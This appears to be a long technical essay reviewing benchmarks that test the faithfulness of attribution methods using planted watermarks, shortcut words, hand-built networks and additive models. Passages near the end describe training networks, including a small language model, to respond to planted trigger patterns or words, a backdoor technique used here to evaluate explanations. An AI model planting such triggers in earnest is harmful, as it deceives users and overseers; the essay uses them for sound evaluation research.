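Suppose r is 0.7. A network that ignores the watermark can do no better than recognise every bird's species, and the new label matches the species for only 70% of images. If r is 0.3, the network should always name the other species, and it would again be right 70% of the time. The original features therefore allow an expected accuracy of at most

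max(r, 1 − r)

Any network whose expected accuracy is above the limit for networks that ignore the watermark must use the watermark. This guarantee is strongest at r = 0.5, where the new labels are coin flips. The limit is then 50%, and a network that uses the watermark can reach 100%.

This applies the earlier rule that a classifier cannot be more accurate than the best one built from the features it uses. Here the evaluator sets that limit in advance, whereas for natural photographs nobody knows it. The result of the coin flip also can't be inferred from anything in the original photograph, so the photograph contains no copy of that information.

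A network could still beat the limit by luck on a finite test set. With N test images and a limit of p*, the probability that a network without the watermark reaches an accuracy of p or more is at most

Σ C(N, n) · (p*)ⁿ · (1 − p*)ᴺ⁻ⁿ, summed from n = pN to N

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n images out of N. Zhou and colleagues had 200 test images for each pair of species. Against a limit of 50%, the probability of scoring 60% or more is about 0.003. Against a limit of 70%, the probability of scoring 75% or more is about 0.07, which is weak evidence. With 1,000 images, it would be about 0.0003. The number of networks matters too. If an evaluator separately tested 100 networks that ignored the watermark, there would be roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one of them reached 60% against the 50% limit.

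High accuracy also sets a minimum on how often the watermark affects the answer. At r = 0.5, every image is equally likely to appear with or without it. If the network gives both versions the same answer, it has an even chance of being right. The network can therefore reach 95% accuracy only if adding or removing the watermark changes its answer for at least 90% of images. At r = 0.9, the same accuracy requires a change for at least 50% of images.

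### Why the scored region has to cover every class

Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom. A network might use only the top strip, classifying an image as negative when that strip has no watermark. For a negative image, a correct attribution would highlight the empty strip at the top. An evaluator who counted only the bottom watermark as the right answer would mark this attribution wrong.

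Zhou and colleagues therefore score attributions by their mass accuracy for the joint effective region, ignoring signs. This region contains every pixel that any class's alteration could have changed.

### Birds with planted artefacts

For their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues collected 1,200 photographs of each species from Flickr and paired species that a network often confused. They altered images in five ways: blurring the edges, darkening the centre, shifting the colours in a stripe, adding random noise to a stripe, and printing a watermark. They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks, a standard convolutional design, each on a random pair of species and a random alteration, with r = 0.5. They scored the 70% of networks that exceeded 95% test accuracy.

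They expected a good method to put nearly all its attribution in the region. None of the five methods did so consistently. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69% of its attribution in regions that covered an average of 40% of the image. A heat map that spread its attribution evenly would have averaged 40%.

The methods were usually better at detecting a watermark than at detecting its absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the networks predict "negative" unless they detect the watermark. A method such as LIME can also hide a watermark that is present more easily than it can create one that isn't. A hospital that relied on these maps could therefore understand the positive predictions but be misled about the negative ones.

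Zhou and colleagues also scored the networks at intermediate stages of training. As accuracy rises, a network must rely more on the alteration, so the score should rise too, but it did so consistently only for SHAP with watermarks. SHAP also found larger watermarks more easily than smaller ones, but people need the most help with artefacts they can't easily see.

Zhou and colleagues varied r from 0.5 to 1 in another 120 networks. They calculated that for a perfect classifier, the Shapley value would give the altered region at least 1.5 − r of the credit, or 80% when r = 0.7. Many of the heat maps gave it less, but that isn't good evidence against them. At r = 1, the formula gives the watermark at least half the credit, even though a network could classify every image by species without using the watermark. The formula relies on the measure of feature use discussed earlier, which counts a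 perfectly predictive feature as fully used even if the network ignores it. Zhou and colleagues call this implication counter-intuitive and leave open whether it is reasonable.

### Articles in beer reviews

The same method works for text. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative, so a model could predict the label only from these articles.

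The first method tested was attention, which gives each word a weight before the network combines the words into a prediction. Some researchers read these weights as attributions. The network was over 97% accurate, but the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, received an average of only 10.3% of the attention across 11 training runs.

They then made the test harder by letting the articles reveal the label in only one half of each review. All the articles in the other half were the same randomly chosen word.

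| Where the useful articles were | Attention on useful articles | Their share of words | Attention on useless articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole review | 10.3% | 7.9% | – |
| First half | 15.9% | 4.1% | 5.9% |
| Second half | 12.0% | 3.8% | 12.6% |

The first-half results varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points. One network attended only to the useful articles, but most did not. A likely reason is that the network processes the whole review before it assigns the attention weights, so its representation of "beer" can already contain information about the article next to it. The network can therefore use the article while attending to "beer".

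Rationale models, in which one part selects a few words and another makes a prediction from those words alone, did better. When all the articles were useful, the models nearly always selected them. When half were useless, the models still selected almost only articles, but some models, especially those trained by reinforcement learning, missed useful articles and chose useless ones. The design guarantees that the prediction comes from the selected words, but not that every selected word contributes to it.

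### What the accuracy leaves unproved

High accuracy guarantees only that the network uses some part of the region. The network might recognise the watermark by a single letter, or classify a review by one of its ten articles. A heat map that highlighted the other letters would then get a perfect score, even though the network ignores those pixels. A high score is therefore weaker evidence for a method than a low score is against it.

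Even a low score may not mean that the attribution is wrong. Suppose x₁ is the watermark and x₃ is the bird in the earlier classifier, which computes x₁ + 0.5x₃. The classifier is always right, but the bird can supply up to a third of its output, and a faithful attribution has to reflect that. Zhou and colleagues argue that a network above 95% accuracy can't be distracted much by features outside the region, but accuracy limits only how often those features change the decision. They could have checked the score by changing the bird while keeping the watermark the same. At r = 0.5 the training images include both species with and without the watermark, so this test wouldn't need unusual images.

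For other values of r, the bird helps predict the label. A network with 100% accuracy at r = 0.8 must use the watermark, but it may also use the bird, and its accuracy doesn't show how much.

It is also uncertain how far the results apply to natural data, because finding a watermark is an easier task for a network than diagnosing cancer. Zhou and colleagues call their tests "unit tests" and recommend them as a dry run before developers explain the model they care about, which seems sensible. A method that misses a watermark responsible for nearly every decision isn't a safe way to look for unknown artefacts, though one that finds it may still miss subtler artefacts.

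### Comparing two networks

The test in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) requires knowing only that a feature matters more to one network than to another, not exactly how important it is. Yang and Kim pasted objects from ten classes onto scenes from ten classes, with 1,000 images for each combination. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. A good attribution method should assign more importance to the object's pixels in the first network than in the second.

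To confirm the difference, they removed parts of the images. The object network's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7% when given only scenes, and the scene network's fell from 94.0% to 9.8% when given only objects on grey. Zhou and colleagues object that such images are off-distribution, so the failures may reflect how the networks handle unfamiliar inputs.

This objection is fair, but the dataset allows a better proof, which doesn't require removing anything. Since every object appears equally often with every scene, a network that ignored the object could name only 10% of objects correctly, so the object network's accuracy of 91.1% proves that it uses the object. The scene network is right for 94% of images, so if objects and scenes are paired at random, exchanging one object for another can change its answer in at most about 12% of cases. The objects therefore affect the two networks' decisions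 very differently.

Zhou and colleagues' other objection applies to a second experiment, in which Yang and Kim pasted dogs into every image of some scene classes. They expected the dog to matter less as more classes included it. But a network can recognise a bamboo forest without the dog, so high accuracy doesn't prove that it uses the dog. Yang and Kim again measured the dog's effect by removing it. When only bamboo forests had dogs, this reduced accuracy on that class from 97% to 78%. The drop stayed between 14 and 21 points until six classes had dogs, then almost disappeared. Yang and Kim describe a general decline, but their figures look more like a single step.

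Of the heat-map methods, Grad-CAM best distinguished between the object and scene networks and most closely followed the drops in accuracy. Guided backpropagation, which passes only positive signals back through the network, showed the dog's edges almost regardless of how many classes contained dogs.

Yang and Kim also designed dog-like patches that leave all of a network's scores nearly unchanged, and counted any large change in attribution as an error. All methods except Grad-CAM and the plain gradient attributed importance to the patch in over 80% of images. But an unchanged output doesn't prove that the network doesn't use the patch, because the patch may have several effects that cancel out, as in the suppressor example.

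### Changing only the labels

Sippy, Bansal and Weld (2020), in *Data Staining*, change only the labels, not the inputs. They pick two words at random, find every review that contains both, and give all these reviews the label that is less common among them. They train a model on the altered labels and check that it follows the new rule on at least 90% of the affected test reviews. An explanation scores well if it ranks the two words near the top.

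The tests covered five types of model and three sets of reviews. A greedy method, which repeatedly removes the word that changes the output most, usually beat LIME and SHAP on the models people can't read directly. LIME and SHAP did better on decision trees.

The 90% check is weaker than Zhou and colleagues' limit because nobody has established how accurate the model could be without the chosen words. If the two words are "cotton" and "candy", for example, the model might instead recognise these reviews by "sugar" and "fairground". An evaluator could estimate this accuracy by deleting both words from the data and training another model.

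Sippy and colleagues recognise the problem and average over several random pairs of words. They calculate that if each word has a perfect copy, the chance that one method unfairly loses to another in all n trials is 1/4ⁿ. But a faithful method can get a lower average without losing every trial, and averaging over word pairs has the same weakness as averaging over networks. Their check on logistic regression and decision trees is more reassuring, because they could read those models directly and found that the chosen words were the most important.

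### Planted words

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, copy some reviews, insert words that occur nowhere else, and set each copy's label by a rule. In the simplest version, one word means class 0 and another means class 1. In a harder version, both words appear and their order determines the label. The copies make the dataset 20% larger, and the original reviews stay in it, so the network also has to learn the normal task.

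Bastings and colleagues tested an LSTM, which reads text one word at a time, and BERT, a pretrained transformer. Both were at least 99.7% accurate on new reviews with planted words, while networks trained only on the original data scored 50%. They use the 50% score to argue that no other words could reveal the label. A stronger reason is that they choose the order of the planted words at random, regardless of the review. This is label reassignment with r = 0.5, so the review's own text allows only 50% accuracy.

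Keeping the original reviews also solves the default-class problem for the single-word rule. A network that treated every review without the first word as class 1 would misclassify ordinary reviews.

The proof is less complete for pairs of planted words, because a network that looked only at whichever word came first would classify every planted review correctly. Bastings and colleagues discourage this by adding one of the words alone to some training reviews without changing their labels. But the two test sets for which they report accuracy don't include such reviews, so the accuracy figures don't prove that the networks use both words.

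The table shows the share of planted words that each method ranked at the top for short film reviews. "Norm" and "mean" are two ways to turn a word's gradient, a long list of numbers, into one score.

| Method | LSTM, one word | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, one word | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, norm | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
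| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.77 |

The gradient norm scores 0.51 for the LSTM, which is what a faithful method would score if the network used only one word of the pair. But LIME, which deletes words and records the network's response, scores 0.85, which suggests that the network responds to both. The gradient norm is therefore probably unfaithful here, but a test on reviews with only one planted word would settle the question.

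Bastings and colleagues conclude that developers looking for simple word shortcuts in BERT should prefer the gradient norm to more complex methods. The results come from a single training run, so they give little evidence of how much the ranking would vary between runs. They show that a method's success on one network doesn't carry over to another, and that a small choice, such as whether to take the norm or the mean, can matter more than the choice of method. Sarpong and Commey still recommend the protocol in their 2026 survey because, unlike human annotations, it gives evidence of what the model relies on.

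### Planted triggers and watermarks since 2024

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, use a technique from security research to train a network to give a chosen answer whenever an image contains a trigger pattern. Any difference between the network's answers to the same image with and without the trigger must then come from the trigger. To score a method, they replace its highest-ranked pixels with those of the clean image and see whether the original answer returns. A method can score well by finding only the part of the trigger that affects the answer. Their other score is the share of the trigger's pixels that the method finds, so it is lower when the method leaves out pixels that don't affect the answer.

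*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) adds watermarks to pictures of zebras. One network classified every picture without a watermark as a horse but classified the watermarked test set perfectly, and the paper concludes that it had learned only the watermark. A network that required both stripes and a watermark would produce the same results. Testing on pictures of horses with watermarks would distinguish the two networks, and label reassignment at r = 0.5 would have included such pictures in the data from the start.

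Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, varied how informative a watermark was. They trained some networks on data where it appeared on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats, some on data where it appeared on half of each, and some on data without it. The first group had an AUC of 0.92 on similar data but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals. All the combinations of animal and watermark had occurred in training, so the drop is good evidence that these networks used the watermark as a clue.

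The attributions barely reflected whether the watermark had been informative in training. In every group, pixels in the watermarked area received about twice the average attribution when the watermark was present. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this score, depending on the method, while whether it had been informative in training explained only 2% to 3%.

Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods mostly highlight conspicuous parts of the image, largely independently of the network. The claim of independence is less well supported, because networks trained without watermarks also did slightly worse when half the test images had one, with an AUC of 0.87 instead of 0.90. The watermark did affect these networks, so the methods were not necessarily wrong to give it some credit. But a highlighted watermark doesn't show that the network uses it as a clue to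 the class.

In another test, Clark and colleagues stored bright pixels as low numbers and dark pixels as high ones. The networks performed about as well as before, but several methods now assigned less attribution to the watermarked area with the watermark than without it. Integrated gradients can behave this way because its usual baseline is zero, which is far from a bright watermark's pixel values under the normal encoding but close to them under the reversed one. An evaluator who planted only bright watermarks would therefore favour methods that highlight high pixel values, even if accuracy proved that every network used the watermark. Planting dark watermarks as well would expose this bias.

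## What do networks with known features show about attribution methods?

Networks with known features can expose an attribution method that gives wrong answers, and sometimes show why. An evaluator who builds the network doesn't have to infer which features it learned. In AttributionLab, Zhang and colleagues set every weight by hand. Other researchers test attribution methods on models whose formulas split into separate terms, or on networks in which they have cut the connections between part of an image and the output.

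### A network that counts colours

The main AttributionLab network is the colour-counting one from the removal experiment. It finds the pixels of each coloured patch and counts them to identify the most common colour. The dark grey background has red, green and blue values of 20.

Its basic part is the ReLU, a unit common in ordinary networks that passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Zhang and colleagues combine ReLUs to test whether a whole number x is greater than i:

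I₍>ᵢ₎(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

This gives 1 if x is greater than i, and 0 otherwise. To detect one particular number N, they subtract two such tests:

I_N(x) = ReLU(I₍>N−1₎(x) − I₍>N₎(x))

For N = 5, an input of 4 fails both tests and gives 0 − 0 = 0. An input of 5 passes only the first and gives 1 − 0 = 1. An input of 6 passes both and gives 1 − 1 = 0.

A colour is three numbers, so the colour detector combines three number detectors:

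C(r, g, b) = ReLU(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) − 2)

Suppose the target is orange, with values of (255, 127, 0). An orange pixel gives 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1. A pixel of (255, 127, 1), which looks the same to the eye, gives 1 + 1 + 0 − 2 = 0.

Convolutional layers then add up the ones. On a 6-by-6 image, a layer whose weights are all 1 can add up each 3-by-3 block, and a second layer can add the four results. Trained networks don't have such uniform weights, so Zhang and colleagues also made a version with uneven weights. One filter might multiply a pixel by 0.3 and another by 0.7, and the next layer adds the two products, so the pixel still counts once. Each colour's count is its score, and softmax converts the scores to probabilities.

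Zhang and colleagues designed the network so that adding or removing any coloured pixel changes the output (sensitivity) and every coloured pixel changes it by the same amount (symmetry). The network therefore can't recognise a square by its corners alone. The answer key gives 1 to each pixel of the winning colour, −1 to each pixel of the other colours and 0 to the background.

The key is less exact than the network. The score for orange is the number of orange pixels, so a green pixel has no effect on it. Green pixels lower the probability of orange only through the softmax, where the other colours don't count equally. If an image has five orange pixels, four green and one blue, the probability of orange is 0.72. Removing a green pixel raises it to 0.87, while removing the blue one raises it only to 0.73. The key is right about which pixels matter and in which direction, but it would be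 reasonable for a method to give each green pixel more negative credit than the blue one.

### Which methods pass

Zhang and colleagues score a heat map by its F1, which combines precision and recall. They first scale the map so that its largest value is 1. Precision is the same as mass accuracy, and recall is the credit on the relevant pixels divided by the number of those pixels. If the first two of four pixels are relevant and the map is (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0), precision and recall both equal 1.5/2, so the F1 is 0.75. A method fails if its F1 is below 0.5.

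| Method | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Black baseline, (0, 0, 0) | Fails |
| Integrated gradients | True background, (20, 20, 20) | Passes |
| Occlusion | Black baseline | Fails |
| Occlusion | True background | Passes |
| LIME | Felzenszwalb segments | Fails |
| LIME | Quickshift segments | Passes, but fails at 0.6 |
| LIME | SAM segments | Passes, also at 0.6 |
| DeepSHAP | Ignoring signs | Passes |
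| DeepSHAP | Positive or negative credit alone | Fails |

Grad-CAM also passed, on positive credit alone and against a smoothed key that allowed for its coarse maps.

The result for integrated gradients depended on the baseline because a black image activates the network's extra channels for unfamiliar colours at every pixel. Changing a background pixel from black to dark grey switches those channels off at that pixel, which changes the output, so integrated gradients assigns attribution to the background.

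The method calculated correctly, and a user who wanted to know how the picture differs from a black one would need the credit it gave to the background. But I think that comparison is unhelpful to the many people who use a black baseline by default and read the map as a list of the pixels that matter. The failure shows that this reading can mislead them.

Even within a single pixel, the credit each colour value receives depends on the baseline. On the straight line from dark grey to orange, the output of the orange detector alone stays at zero until the last 1/362 of the way. Integrated gradients assigns 0.649 to red, 0.296 to green and 0.055 to blue. With black as the baseline, it assigns 0.668, 0.332 and 0. Blue's share is 0 because black and orange have the same blue value, even though the detector would not respond to the pixel if that value were different. Although we know this function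 completely, we can't say how much blue contributed until we choose a baseline.

LIME's results depend on how an algorithm divides the image into segments, because LIME gives every pixel in a segment the same credit. If a segment covers part of a patch and some background, LIME credits both. Segments from SAM, a neural network trained to outline objects, gave the best results. A user can't check whether a photograph's segments match the groups of pixels that a trained network treats alike, so the only practical advice is to try several segmentation algorithms.

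DeepSHAP approximates SHAP for neural networks by passing differences from a baseline back through the layers. It found the coloured pixels but often gave them the wrong sign, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that it isn't effective at determining the direction of a contribution. However, they ran it with the black baseline that made integrated gradients fail, and don't report a run with the grey one. On their other network, which counts white pixels on black, DeepSHAP was nearly perfect with a black baseline. But no pixel in that network has a negative ground-truth attribution, so the result doesn't show whether the sign errors came from DeepSHAP or the baseline.

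### Models that add up separate terms

Some models are simple enough that their formulas give the correct attributions. A logistic regression adds up weighted features and converts the sum to a probability P. The sum equals the log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), so each feature's term in the log-odds is its weight times its value. If the log-odds are 2x₁ − x₂ and the input is (3, 4), the terms are 6 and −4, the log-odds are 2 and the probability is 0.88.

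Akhavan Rahnama argues that this key avoids the blame problem because it comes from the model under study and the evaluator changes nothing. Earlier benchmarks used the weights themselves as the key, here (2, −1), which are the same for every input.

In *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?*, Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2023) tested LIME and SHAP against the known terms of additive models on 40 tabular datasets. Both methods passed for linear regression but frequently failed for logistic regression and for naive Bayes, another simple classifier whose log-odds are a sum. The most accurate explanations were not necessarily those that did best on removal tests, which is further evidence that removal scores can't replace a known answer.

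Some of the disagreement in such tests can come from how a contribution is defined. SHAP measures each feature from its average, so with averages of 1 and 4 it gives (4, 0) for the log-odds above, and a comparison with (6, −4) would count that as an error. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, correct for this by adding each term's average back. Here the terms average 2 and −4, so SHAP's answer becomes (6, −4) and matches exactly.

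A term can also contain several features. Suppose a model computes x₁ + x₂x₃ and the input is (1, 2, 3). The terms are 1 and 6, but an attribution has three scores, one for each feature. The matching algorithm links each term to the scores for its features, then compares the total of the terms with the total of the scores in each linked group. Here it compares the score for x₁ with 1, and the sum of the scores for x₂ and x₃ with 6.

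This is fair to methods that divide an interaction differently, but it is also lenient. The attributions (1, 3, 3), (1, 6, 0) and (1, 100, −94) all get a perfect result. Groups can also merge. One of their own examples is

x₁ + exp(x₄) + log(x₁x₄) + x₄/x₁

in which the last two terms link x₁ to x₄, so only the sum of the two scores matters. In Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, the two researchers acknowledge that a model which combined all its features in one term, as most deep networks do, would make the comparison meaningless. They therefore also report how closely the matched groups overlap.

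Carmichael and Scheirer tested five attribution methods on 2,000 randomly generated formulas. SHAP did best, and every method got worse as the formulas had more features and more interactions. They also trained additive models on real data. On three datasets, covering house prices, reoffending and credit, SHAP's cosine distance from the models' known feature contributions was at most 0.003, where 0 is a perfect match. LIME's ranged from 0.062 to 0.949.

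SHAP did best on these models largely because of how it and the key are defined. If a model is a sum of separate groups, the common version of SHAP gives each group exactly its contribution minus that contribution's average, so adding the average back gives the value in the key. SHAPR, a version that takes correlations between features into account, did worse, which surprised Carmichael and Scheirer. It spreads credit to features that carry information about others, as the conditional version did in the three-feature model at the start, and that counts as a mistake under this key.

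SHAP probably got worse on complicated formulas because the software doesn't evaluate every combination of features. The definitions can't be the cause, since an exact calculation would still match every group. A known answer is most useful in cases like this, because it lets researchers distinguish an approximation error from a disagreement about what an attribution means.

### Generated formulas and rules

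Guidotti (2021) proposed generating synthetic classifiers together with their explanations. One of his generators, SenecaRC, builds a random polynomial. It computes the correct attribution for an input by taking the polynomial's derivatives at the nearest point on the decision boundary.

This key describes the model when the polynomial is itself the classifier, which is the use Carmichael and Scheirer describe. Akhavan Rahnama describes a use in which the evaluator trains a network on data from the polynomial, so the key describes the data and the blame problem returns.

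The two also object to derivatives as a measure of contribution. If a classifier takes the sign of the score 2x₁ − x₂, the score's derivatives are 2 and −1 everywhere. At the input (0, 3), the terms 2x₁ and −x₂ are 0 and −3, so x₁ has the larger derivative but contributes nothing to the score. The signs can also disagree, because a feature with a weight of −1 and a value of −2 has a negative derivative but adds 2 to the score.

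Choosing a measure is even harder when the network follows a rule. Suppose a classifier approves every applicant with an income above 50 and debts below 10. The evaluator knows that it uses only income and debts, so any credit for age is wrong. But the output's derivatives are zero for almost every applicant, and there is no natural way to say how much of an approval came from income.

### Cutting off part of the image

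Rao, Böhle and Schiele, in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, keep a trained network's weights and change its connections. They test attribution methods on four photographs arranged in a 2-by-2 grid. In the ordinary version of this test, the network processes the whole grid, and the evaluator expects the attribution for "dog" to fall on the dog. But if another square shows a dog of a different breed, the network may be using that square too.

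In DiFull, Rao and colleagues' version, each of the four photographs goes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classifier. The other three photographs cannot affect that classifier's score, so any credit they receive for it is certainly wrong. Rao and colleagues also put two photographs of the same class in opposite corners. A method that highlights everything typical of the class, whether or not the network used it, will highlight both.

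Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all positions, so it credited the dogs in both corners even though only one affected the score. Layer-CAM, a related method that doesn't average, avoided this mistake. RISE credited some disconnected pixels because its random masks happened to hide or reveal them together with pixels that mattered.

Occlusion did well, and gradient-based methods were nearly perfect. Gradients do well here automatically, because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is always zero. In the ordinary grid, pixel-level gradients were almost as likely to fall outside the right photograph as inside it.

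A method could therefore get a perfect DiFull score by putting all its credit on one random pixel of the connected photograph. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't judge attributions within that photograph, because nobody knows which parts of it the network used.

Ordinary networks don't have disconnected corners, and Rao and colleagues call DiFull a constructed setting. But DiFull isolates a specific fault in Grad-CAM, its averaging, which could also mislead users of any ordinary network that treats different positions differently.

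### Hand-built and trained networks side by side

The main objection to all these tests is that the models are unlike the networks people want explained. The AttributionLab colour detector responds to one exact shade and ignores even a shade one step away. Zhang and colleagues chose familiar components, and their white-pixel network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters. But they concede that their models do not fully resemble trained ones.

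In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) measured how much the difference matters. They wrote small networks by hand, each with one kind of behaviour, and trained ordinary networks on the same data. The table gives the mean squared error (lower is better) of four methods in two of the tests. Some features cancel others in the first test, and the network computes a logical OR in the second.

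| Method | Cancelling, hand-built | Cancelling, trained | OR, hand-built | OR, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.175 | 0.108 | 3.287 | 0.066 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.034 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.010 | 0.034 |
| LIME, linear | 0.179 | 0.253 | 0.064 | 0.063 |

Gradient × input would look useless for OR on the hand-built network but respectable on the trained one. The figures for trained networks are less certain, because Lee and colleagues scored attributions for both kinds of network against the same ground truth, which for trained networks again relies on the low-error assumption.

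Attribution methods can miss features that cancel each other. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(x − 10c), where c is a switch that cancels x. With x = 3 and c = 1, the output and gradient are both 0. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero also assigns 0 to both features, because the unit stays off along the whole path. The Shapley values are 1.5 for x and −1.5 for c, which shows that the two features oppose each other. Lee and colleagues suggest that trained networks spread the cancellation over many units, so that fewer gradients vanish.

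Both answers in the example add up to the correct total of zero. Lee and colleagues define the correct attributions by replacing inputs with a baseline value, usually 0, so their error figures also depend on the baseline. One of their other tests uses features for which zero is meaningful. For example, a patient's heart rate of zero contributes nothing when the baseline is zero but a great deal when the baseline is 70.

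Their clearest success concerned DeepLIFT, a method on which DeepSHAP builds. They built a network in which some features add the same amount to every class's score and so can't affect the probabilities. DeepLIFT, as implemented in the widely used library Captum, had an average error of 62.9 on this network. They traced the error to a normalisation step that Captum applied in the wrong place, and correcting this reduced the error to zero. On the trained networks, the faulty version had an error of only 0.002, so an evaluator who used only trained networks would probably have missed the bug.

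Zhang and colleagues suggest extending their approach to transformers by adding a hand-set attention module, but no published attribution benchmark seems to do this. Lee and colleagues come closest, with a small language model trained to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contains a trigger word. In the version that responded most reliably, removing one word at a time assigned all the credit to the trigger, while integrated gradients assigned it only 4%. The training fixes the model's behaviour but not its internal workings, so this is closer to planting a shortcut than to setting weights by hand. The test also favours the removal method, because deleting the trigger stops the response.

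### What a failure refutes

Inventors of attribution methods usually claim that a method works on a whole class of models, such as all convolutional networks. Zhang and colleagues make this claim precise by defining a method as faithful for a class at level γ if its faithfulness score is at least γ for every model in the class. One model with a lower score therefore refutes the claim, even if nobody would ever use that model.

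The refutation holds only under three conditions. The model must belong to the class the claim covers, so a failure on a hand-built network does not refute a claim restricted to trained networks. The evaluator must have run the method correctly, which the fault in Captum shows cannot be assumed. The answer key must also match what the method is meant to measure. Crediting a disconnected photograph, as Grad-CAM does, is wrong under any reasonable definition of contribution, because nothing in that photograph can change the output. The credit that integrated gradients gives to the background is wrong only under the definition that takes dark grey as the baseline.

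A method's failure in one test does not predict how it will do elsewhere. Carmichael and Scheirer write that a method that does badly on additive models shouldn't be expected to do well on black boxes. This is a sensible caution, but the results for OR suggest that it can be wrong. Zhang and colleagues looked for the same weaknesses in VGG-16, a standard trained network, and found that changing the baseline or the segments again changed the maps. This confirms that the settings matter on trained networks, but it doesn't show which maps were right.

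Success proves much less, since it covers only the models tested. A program that highlighted every pixel that wasn't dark grey would get a perfect unsigned score on the AttributionLab colour images without running the network. An evaluator could detect this by building a second network that ignores green and running both networks on the same image. The correct attribution for the green pixels would be zero for the second network but not for the first, so only a method whose output depends on the network could get both right. Building the second network takes only a small edit when the weights are set by hand.
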